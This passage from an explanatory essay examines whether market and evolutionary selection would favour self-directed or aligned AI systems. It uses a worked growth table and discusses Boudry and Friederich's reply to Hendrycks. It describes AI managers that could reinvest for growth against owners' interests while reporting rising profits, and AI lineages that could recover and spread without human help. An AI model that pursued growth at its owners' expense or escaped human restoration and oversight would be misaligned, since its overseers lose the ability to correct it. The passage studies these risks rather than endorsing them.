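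To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose that in an ordinary year the number of self-directed copies doubles and the number of aligned copies increases by half. One year in five, a shared failure leaves only a tenth of the self-directed copies, while people restore all the aligned ones.

| Share of copies that are aligned | Growth in an ordinary year | Growth in a failure year | Growth over five years |
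|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2.00 | × 0.10 | × 1.6 |
| 71% | × 1.64 | × 0.74 | × 5.4 |
| All | × 1.50 | × 1.00 | × 5.1 |

The self-directed lineage grows fastest in four years out of five but loses most of its gains in the fifth. Over many years, selection favours the lineage with the highest compounded growth, meaning the highest average logarithm of yearly growth. Here, about 71 per cent of the copies in that lineage are aligned. It resembles the cautious firms in Dutta and Radner's model, which gave up some value for a better chance of lasting.

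Alignment has this advantage only if people direct their help accurately and the AI systems need it. If people restored aligned and self-directed copies equally, the aligned copies would give something up and get nothing in return. If self-directed copies could restore nine-tenths of themselves without help, their lineage would grow 14-fold in five years and far outgrow the others.

Lo and Zhao think both conditions could weaken. AI systems may learn to recover without people, and a growing number of them may have to share a limited amount of human help. Checking which systems deserve help also takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit, so each person has a reason to leave it to others, just as small shareholders have a reason to let others supervise managers.

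The model predicts little about the size of individual firms. It describes the spread of a type of AI system, which could spread through a thousand small, profitable firms as easily as through one huge company. Whether those small firms would pay out their profits depends on what people reward. Owners who renewed an AI manager's contract only when it had earned them a good return would be selecting for value maximization.

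### Objections to evolutionary arguments about AI

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argued in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that AI development is more like domesticating animals than like evolution in the wild. They were replying to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that competition would favour selfish AI systems. Developers and customers choose which systems to copy, and they can choose obedient and harmless ones, just as breeders chose docile dogs. Even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish systems if buyers don't want them.

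The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues partly supports this view, because the payment rule that people had chosen decided which agents spread. It also shows the weakness of relying on domestication, because selecting agents by the wrong measure produces the wrong behavior. In the experiment, a rule meant to save money produced useless answers. Owners measure profit more carefully than most things, which should make it harder for an AI manager to sacrifice profit for growth unnoticed. But a manager that reinvests everything can report rising profits for years even when the owners would have done better with dividends.

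Market selection may also be too slow to shape how AI managers behave. Among human-run firms, profitability explains only a few per cent of the differences in growth, so the market is slow to favour the more profitable ones. Developers release new AI models every few months, and an owner can replace every copy of an old one in a day. The market would rarely have time to select among AI managers before their owners switched to a new model, unless developers trained each new model on the behaviour of the firms that had grown most.

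Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. Lo and Zhao's model supports this concern, because in it alignment loses its advantage once AI systems no longer need people to restore them. Luna and Mona are far from that independent, because both still rely on Andon Labs to pay for their mistakes.
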